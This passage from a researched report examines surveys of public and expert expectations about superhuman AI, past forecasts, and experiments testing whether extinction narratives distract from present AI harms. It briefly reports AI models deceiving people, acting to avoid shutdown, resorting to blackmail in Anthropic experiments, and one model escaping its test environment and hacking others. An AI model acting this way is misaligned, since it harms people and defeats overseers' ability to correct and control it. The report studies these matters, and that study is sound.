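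| Low | 15% | 54% | 48% |

Expectation and concern rise together across the three groups. This would happen if expecting superhuman AI made people afraid of it, but the quiz partly measures the fear it is supposed to predict. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, and somebody who believes both is likely to score higher and also to be more frightened.

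The other problem is that a pattern can exist between groups when there is almost none between individuals. Suppose that within each group, people who expect superhuman AI are no more concerned about extinction than people who don't. In all the groups combined, 67 per cent of those who expect superhuman AI would be concerned, compared with 64 per cent of everyone else, a difference of three points, even though the table appears to show a strong connection. The real difference could be much larger, but we would have to compare individuals to find out.

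People can also call extinction a good reason not to build something without fearing that it will happen. Oddly, only 66 per cent of the whole sample called it a good reason, and 23 per cent called it a bad one. Perhaps those who called it a bad reason thought extinction too unlikely to count, or forgot that "good" on this scale meant a good reason not to do something.

People who use AI a lot think more highly of its abilities than other people do, but worry about it less. In July 2026 YouGov found that heavy users were more likely than people who rarely or never use AI to say that it is better than humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. In Anthropic's survey, the 6 per cent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm listed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29 per cent of heavy users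 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, against 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month.

The pattern is similar by age. In YouGov's poll for The Economist, 21 per cent of adults under 45 rated AI's reasoning above humans', compared with 14 per cent of older people. The younger group was also more hopeful, with 45 per cent expecting AI to affect their own lives positively and 32 per cent negatively. Among those aged 45 and over, 31 per cent expected a positive effect and 38 per cent a negative one.

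People who think highly of today's AI tend to be less worried about it. This doesn't show that admiring AI makes people calm, because those who already like it are more likely to use it, and using it may also teach them where it fails. It also doesn't show how expecting a superintelligence affects people. Someone can be impressed by a chatbot without thinking about what comes after it, and a person who expects its successors to take over may refuse to use one for that reason.

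A survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly could distinguish between some of these explanations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center could do this because 1,241 adults answered its questions in early 2026 and again in the summer. If it asked them about superintelligence, it could see whether those who came to expect it between interviews also became more afraid, and whether the expectation or the fear came first. So far, its published questions about the effects of AI cover privacy, jobs, utility bills and the creative arts, but not AI surpassing human intelligence.

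## What specialists expect and what they fear

People who work on AI know more about it than the public does, but surveys of them have many of the same weaknesses as opinion polls. Knowing how to train a neural network also doesn't make someone good at predicting what machines will do in thirty years.

### Surveys of researchers, 2012 to 2023

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. They contacted 549 people, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent thought there was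 an even chance of such machines by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. One in six said the probability would never reach 90 per cent, and the medians exclude those answers.

The median respondent estimated that, if such a machine existed, machines would have a 10 per cent chance of greatly surpassing every human in most professions within two years and a 75 per cent chance of doing so within thirty. Like Good, most respondents therefore expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI, but they did not expect a sudden explosion.

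In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences and might be predisposed to expect early success. The figures support him, since the AGI group's median date was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences that two of the groups attended. In those groups, 49 and 65 per cent replied, compared with 29 per cent of the most cited authors and 10 per cent of the Greek association.

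In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used a stricter milestone than Müller and Bostrom's, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by 2061. That is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's date, but the surveys used different milestones and different respondents, so the gap doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019, which put the 50 per cent date for machines that can do every or almost every human task at 2060.

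The largest survey took place in the autumn of 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, about 15 per cent of those invited. The survey kept the 2016 definition, and the combined forecast was now a 10 per cent chance that machines would meet it by 2027 and an even chance by 2047.

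### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

Grace and colleagues also asked some of the researchers when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Those researchers gave it an even chance of happening by 2116. This is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply by 2047, it's hard to see why they would need another 69 years to do every job.

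Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several possibilities. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" does. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them not to.

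A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Half of the researchers gave the year by which they thought there would be a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of machines that could do every task. The other half gave the probability that such machines would exist in 10, 20 or 50 years. The chance reached 50 per cent in 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. Grace and colleagues had assigned people to the two versions at random, so the wording must have caused most or all of this gap. The gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date had moved since their 2022 survey, but that shift seems real because both surveys combined the two versions.

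The 2047 date that headlines give for when experts expect AI to surpass humans is an average of estimates from two methods, which differ by 17 years. It also applies to only one of two definitions of that milestone, and the dates for the two definitions are 69 years apart.

### What researchers fear

Some specialists worried about machines taking over long before ChatGPT. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom quote his report that about half of those who answered a question about an eventual takeover called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

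In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent thinks such an outcome is unlikely, and 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of that 68 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

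Like the public, researchers worried more about harms that don't require superintelligence. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that 86 per cent thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures were 79 per cent for manipulation of public opinion, 73 per cent for authoritarian misuse and 71 per cent for inequality.

### Forecasts from 2026

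All these surveys predate the AI of 2026. In April and May of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives their forecasts for when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

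Both dates assume that such AI will arrive this century. A forecaster who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of that, and an even chance of arrival by 2050 if it does happen, sees only a 35 per cent chance of it by 2050. The milestone would also be delayed if the best people stayed ahead of AI in even one occupation, so someone who gives a date in the middle of the century may still expect AI to transform most office work much sooner.

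### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

Employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, expect much faster progress. In August 2026 the company polled 1,334 of them, from every department, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. Respondents saw a list of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and estimated when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for that.

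The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about the next four years. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of staff and 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of US workers, expected that AI could do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. On average, staff thought AI could do 75 per cent of their work, while US workers thought it could do 28 per cent of theirs.

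The true gap may be a little wider. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, reports that the public could answer "don't know", and that 12 to 21 per cent did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these people out. If the share was similar for the Nobel question, only 31 to 34 per cent of all the adults said yes. But the public may be catching up. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share saying yes had risen from 39 to 44 per cent.

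Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to estimate the growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for the staff. Even the lower figure is about twice America's usual growth rate. Most of the public respondents would probably not have predicted it if asked directly, so these figures are results of the model rather than people's own forecasts.

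One explanation for the gap is selection. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who think AI is overrated seldom apply to work there, so a poll of its staff about the future of AI would mostly reach people who already believe AI will be powerful.

They may also have an interest in believing it. Nolan describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. That value depends partly on investors expecting rapid progress, so employees who own shares benefit if those expectations last. But the staff didn't rate today's AI far above the public's rating, as they probably would have if they had simply been promoting their product. Wishful thinking is harder to rule out, because it can affect beliefs about 2030 more easily than beliefs about today's AI, which staff can check in their own work.

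Sacher and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the staff have had a different experience of AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They also followed the same employees over time and found that each one's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Hiring unusual people can't explain that rise, because the study compares each person with their earlier self.

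This makes it likely that the experience is real, but not that it produced the expectation. Somebody who joined in 2024 already convinced that AI would transform science would have had the same experience and given the same answer. Anthropic could test this by asking new employees what they expect before their first day and again a year later. If 91 per cent already expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 before they start, working there explains very little of the expectation.

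Another finding fits either explanation. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that staff and the public have similar views of how the labour market works but different beliefs about AI. However, a company might well attract people who expect AI to improve quickly and have ordinary views on economics.

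Among the public, people with more experience of AI tend to worry less about it. In Anthropic's large survey of late 2025, 54 per cent of people who used AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who never used it. *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, an Axios column (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), describes the technology as underwhelming in daily use but "terrifying in its trajectory". That may be part of the explanation, since an office worker who uses AI to draft emails learns what it can do today, whereas people who build one model after another also see how quickly it changes.

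### Two outlooks among experts

Specialists who agree on when AI will surpass human intelligence can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. To find out why, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the 1,090 people he emailed, 111 (10 per cent) replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

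Field found that the answers fell into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that people can always turn a misbehaving system off. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. The professions differed sharply over the statement that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers gave it an average of 1.3, while industry professionals gave it 2.7 and academics 2.9.

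Those last two averages are near the middle of the scale, so many academics and engineers must be undecided or divided. The outlooks also overlap. Seventy-seven per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. Those answers are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still be serious, but together they fit neither outlook. Field's diagram links beliefs whose correlation is at least 0.25, and at that minimum one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

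The experts who saw AI as a tool knew less about the ideas behind the worry. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents, and 70 per cent of the academics, had at most heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis about goals that are useful for almost any purpose. (Field's abstract says that just 21 per cent had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with his table.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about a few standard topics in machine learning.

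Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should begin by explaining the concepts. This assumes that learning about the arguments makes people worry, but it may be that worried people seek out the arguments. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are more likely to believe in it, but that doesn't show that teaching sceptics the vocabulary would persuade them. An engineer can also understand why a machine might resist its operators without having heard the technical term. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship to which Field belonged. It makes it plausible that many experts have dismissed an argument they don't know well, but it can't show how many would change their minds if they knew it better. Field tried to test this by giving participants short texts to read, but the figures above come from before the reading.

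### Whether an early date goes with greater concern

If expecting machines to surpass us soon makes people more afraid, specialists with early dates should be more worried than their colleagues. Müller and Bostrom's four groups seem to fit this pattern. The last two columns give the average probability each group assigned to the best and worst of five outcomes:

| Group | Even chance of human-level machines | Extremely good | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
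|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 2040 | 28% | 24% |
| Philosophy conference | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Most cited authors | 2050 | 20% | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 2050 | 31% | 6% |

The group with the earliest date gave the highest probability of catastrophe. But the philosophers gave catastrophe more than twice the probability that the most cited authors did, though their dates differed by only two years. Something other than the date must explain that difference, perhaps how much time the philosophers had spent on the arguments for danger. The AGI group also gave a fairly high probability to an extremely good outcome, so its members seem to have expected AI to have enormous effects, and not only harmful ones.

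Comparisons with the public give mixed evidence on whether people who expect advanced AI sooner also worry more about it. The Americans polled in 2018 expected a much earlier date than the researchers surveyed in 2016, and also a worse result. On a scale from −2 to 2, *High-level machine intelligence* puts the public's average expectation at −0.17 and the researchers' at 0.08 (very slightly good). But Anthropic's staff expect faster progress than the public does, and insiders in general are not more worried. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center describes a "night and day" difference between AI experts, who are very optimistic, and an increasingly apprehensive public. Pew's experts are not Anthropic's staff, however, and may not expect the same dates.

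Comparing individuals would be better than comparing groups. The finding about jobs does this. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, which suggests that expectation and concern go together for this fear. Field's survey comes close to answering the question about catastrophe, because 42 per cent of his experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and this belief was strongly correlated with others about risk. But the statement combines the date with the worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and isn't worried would reject it, and so would someone who expects AGI in 2100 and is worried. Field also uses "timelines" to mean when people think we should build AGI, not when they expect it.

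If AI will surpass human intelligence soon, some people have good reason to be more afraid, because there is less time to learn how to give machines the right goals. This reason doesn't apply to people who think that problem is easy or impossible to solve.

### How past forecasts have done

Some old forecasts have already failed. Good's dates of 1978 and 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Müller and Bostrom report that in Michie's 1972 poll, 1 per cent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within ten years, 17 per cent chose twenty years, 19 per cent fifty and 25 per cent more than fifty. These figures add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people, not percentages. That would fit the statement in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) that most respondents said fifty years or more. If so, 18 people wrongly expected it by 1992, but most respondents were sensibly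 cautious.

Others were too cautious. At a 2006 conference to mark fifty years of AI research, 41 per cent of 123 participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than fifty years. Even enthusiasts underestimated how soon some abilities would arrive. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference estimated an even chance that AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also didn't foresee which method would work. Artificial neural networks came fourth among the approaches they thought likely to contribute most, chosen by 40 per cent, while 48 per cent chose cognitive science.

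The best-known forecasts, of the year when machines will match or surpass people, mostly can't be scored yet. But they can be compared with one another:

| Asked in | Source | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040 | about 27 |
| 2016 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues' second survey | 2060 | 38 |
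| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if this century | 24 |

Müller and Bostrom mention an old complaint that such predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks. Three of the six rows fit it, though the definitions differ. The three surveys by Grace and her colleagues used the same definition, and their date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT came out. Researchers apparently revised their forecasts after seeing what AI could do. Those who answered in both 2016 and 2019 had pushed their combined date back from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the shift could be chance.

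Forecasts about particular tasks can be checked sooner. In 2023, researchers expected that AI would take 17 years to be able to install the wiring in a new house, 22 to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve long-standing open problems. Three years later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture.

Judging the survey by its worst misses would be unfair. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, about half of the tasks would become feasible before their even-chance dates, some of them long before. A proper assessment would have to score all 39 tasks, and it would have to wait, because a task forecast for 2033 that isn't feasible yet can't be counted as late.

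Some forecasts have been too early and others too late, so nobody can correct a new one by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. The researchers who were wrong about mathematics had published in the leading AI venues within the past year and were forecasting work close to their own field. Specialists who now name a year for superintelligence are making a harder prediction about something nobody has seen.

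## Experiments on what such stories do to people's worries

Surveys can't show whether expecting more from AI makes people worry more about it, but experimenters can get closer to an answer by randomly choosing who reads about a coming catastrophe. The largest of these experiments tested the common criticism that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

### The distraction argument

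Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made this charge in 2016, before ChatGPT, when they warned in Nature that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the related point that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell, but the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

The argument became prominent in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

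Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from two premises. One is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they ask to regulate themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future dangers.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

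The other premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI is doing now.

The best case for the argument starts from the observation by Blake Richards and his co-authors that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. If a prime minister holds a summit on extinction, journalists and funders may focus on it too. Companies also have a motive to encourage this, because a company that warns about a machine it hasn't built yet looks responsible without admitting to anything it could be sued over. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender add in Scientific American that too much of the research policymakers might rely on comes from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics.

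But people might give extinction the attention they used to give something unrelated to AI, and those who read about one danger of AI might go on to read about the others.

The argument also has two versions. In the individual version, a person who hears about extinction cares less about biased software or lost jobs. In the institutional version, governments and foundations devote less money, staff and legislation to present harms than they otherwise would. Either could be true without the other, since a foundation's board can redirect its grants while public opinion stays the same. The four effects that Swoboda and colleagues list mostly concern institutions, but the experiments test individuals.

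### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate dangers, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in subject.

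Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
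| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

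The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, with ratings rising by 0.28, or 7 per cent of the scale's range. Six of the seven ratings of present harms also rose, though mostly by amounts that chance could explain. If the individual version were right, they should have fallen. In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

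The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where readers of the existential headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The distraction argument predicts such a fall, and relative to its scale it is about as large as the rise in fear of catastrophe. When the question was repeated in Study 3 with more people, there was a slight rise. The margin of error, worked out from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely.

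Participants rated each danger separately, so they could easily give them all high marks, whereas someone with one evening a week to volunteer has to choose which danger to work on. Hoes and Gilardi did have some participants rank the dangers and asked some to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main test of the distraction argument uses the separate ratings.

Some readers have concluded more than the result supports. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Freire and colleagues likewise treat the experiments as evidence against the distraction claim for individuals,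 but leave open how such talk affects institutional agendas, funding and regulation. The participants were not dividing budgets or drafting laws, so their answers can't show what a minister or a foundation would do.

### Money, staff and law

The evidence on whether talk of extinction draws institutions' attention away from present harms is observational. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked for signs that present harms received less attention after extinction became a major topic that spring.

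Grunewald found few signs that interest in existential risk had drawn attention away from AI's present-day harms. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for several prominent critics of present-day AI held steady or increased, and some of the critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. A statistical model of the searches suggested that interest in existential risk had reduced interest in copyright and increased interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The estimates also rest on the doubtful assumption that nothing apart from general interest in AI was driving both kinds of search.

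The grants are more direct evidence, because they are the resource critics feared losing. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the change in mood. And nobody can observe how much the foundations would have given without the talk of extinction.

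One piece of Grunewald's evidence conflicted with the rest. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, thought this made sense for an international meeting because a global danger needs global discussion more than local dangers do. Swoboda and colleagues repeat this defence and compare the summit to climate conferences, which focus on warming rather than habitat loss.

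Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, also answer the other parts of the argument. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy discussions too, usually by playing risks down, so the prominence of AI executives may just reflect their money and power. A company that frightened people about AI to avoid regulation would also risk making voters demand more of it. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These are fair points, but an executive can take advantage of a fear without having started it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which somebody worried about extinction might think ineffective.

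*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes loss of control as a fringe concern that became a mainstream political and institutional priority in under three years. If so, the institutional version is right that institutions came to pay more attention to catastrophe. Its other claim, that present harms received less attention than they otherwise would have, is much harder to establish. Suppose a regulator has 100 staff working on present harms and hires 50 more to work on catastrophic risk. The share working on present harms drops from 100 to 67 per cent, although the number stays the same. Whether this counts as a distraction depends on how the government would otherwise have spent the money for the new posts.

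According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The article also argues that both sides of this debate pay too little attention to poorer countries such as Kenya, where organised disinformation was harming people before chatbots existed.

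### Longer readings and a live audience

A longer text might have more effect than five headlines, which take only a minute or two to read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 Americans seven or eight pages each. Most read neutral explanations of AI, but 97 read what the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. It contained parts of an overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report by Anthropic on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

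On a five-point scale, the Doomsday readers' view of AI's effect on society worsened by 0.40 points, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Both ratings rose slightly among people who read the neutral texts. Humanlike language in those texts, such as saying that a model "thinks", made little or no difference, so content seems to matter more than wording.

Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell by 0.14 among the Doomsday readers, but the questions before and after reading were different. One question beforehand was whether people may rely too much on AI, while one afterwards was whether people may be unable to turn AI off, which is harder to agree with. Agreement fell more in the groups that read neutral texts, by 0.29 to 0.75, so the warnings probably made people more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been.

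The Doomsday packet had no clear effect on how capable people expected AI to become. Among those with an opinion, the share who thought AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years fell from 35 per cent before reading to 31 per cent afterwards, a change that chance could explain. People may therefore become gloomier about AI without expecting it to be more capable. The share who thought AI would replace human experts and put them out of a job rose by 9 percentage points, but the evidence for this change is inconclusive by the researchers' standard. If the rise is real, it counts against the individual version of the distraction argument, according to which people who read about catastrophe will worry less about jobs.

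*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the book with Yudkowsky, argued for 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after, including how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

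The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two experts changed their answers, so their average means little. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half did not complete both surveys. There was no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may want to agree with him even in an anonymous poll. But that alone doesn't obviously explain why newcomers changed their answers so much more than people who already knew the arguments, and it is more likely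 that the newcomers had more to learn.

### Experts who have heard it before

Field tried something similar with the AI experts in his survey. He randomly gave each of them one of four passages:

- Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, on why machines might not do what people want
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"
- a dramatic forecast of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
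- a Wired article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, for comparison

The experts rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The alarming passages had about the same effect as the Wired article. The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing.

Field suggests that the experts have settled worldviews and may become defensive when challenged. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Of the 111 experts, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Their answers varied so much that a simple comparison of two groups would detect only a difference of about 0.7 or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading would be more sensitive, but could still easily miss an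 effect as small as the 0.28 that Hoes and Gilardi found.

The Forecasting Research Institute found better evidence that informed people are hard to persuade. In a tournament that began in 2022, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, rather than minutes, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

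The Forecasting Research Institute then concentrated on AI. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about existential risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The institute reports that the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one would take evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe were coming as if it were not. It's hard to imagine any argument that strong, so the sceptics could have conceded several points and still ended up far below 20 per cent.

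### Leading with jobs and children

Campaigners want to know what to say to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method forced people to choose between messages, unlike the separate ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

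Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Messages about extinction may still have an effect, since one message in any set must rank last even if all of them are persuasive. Nobody measured the participants' worries before and after, or checked whether they went on to sign a petition or call a politician. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also lower a theme's average considerably. The average for mental health dropped sharply because of a single message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real.

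Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

They also work in advocacy, at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they want the public to demand stricter rules. They take extinction seriously, but they plan to win support by talking about jobs and children, and then to secure safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also protect people against a catastrophe. Here, people worried about extinction are trying to draw attention to present harms, which is the reverse of the distraction argument.

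Another approach is to tell both stories in order. In July and August 2026 the communications firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ending with future catastrophe. The firm says this worked with all four groups. Focus groups are small, though, and the summary doesn't compare this order with the reverse.

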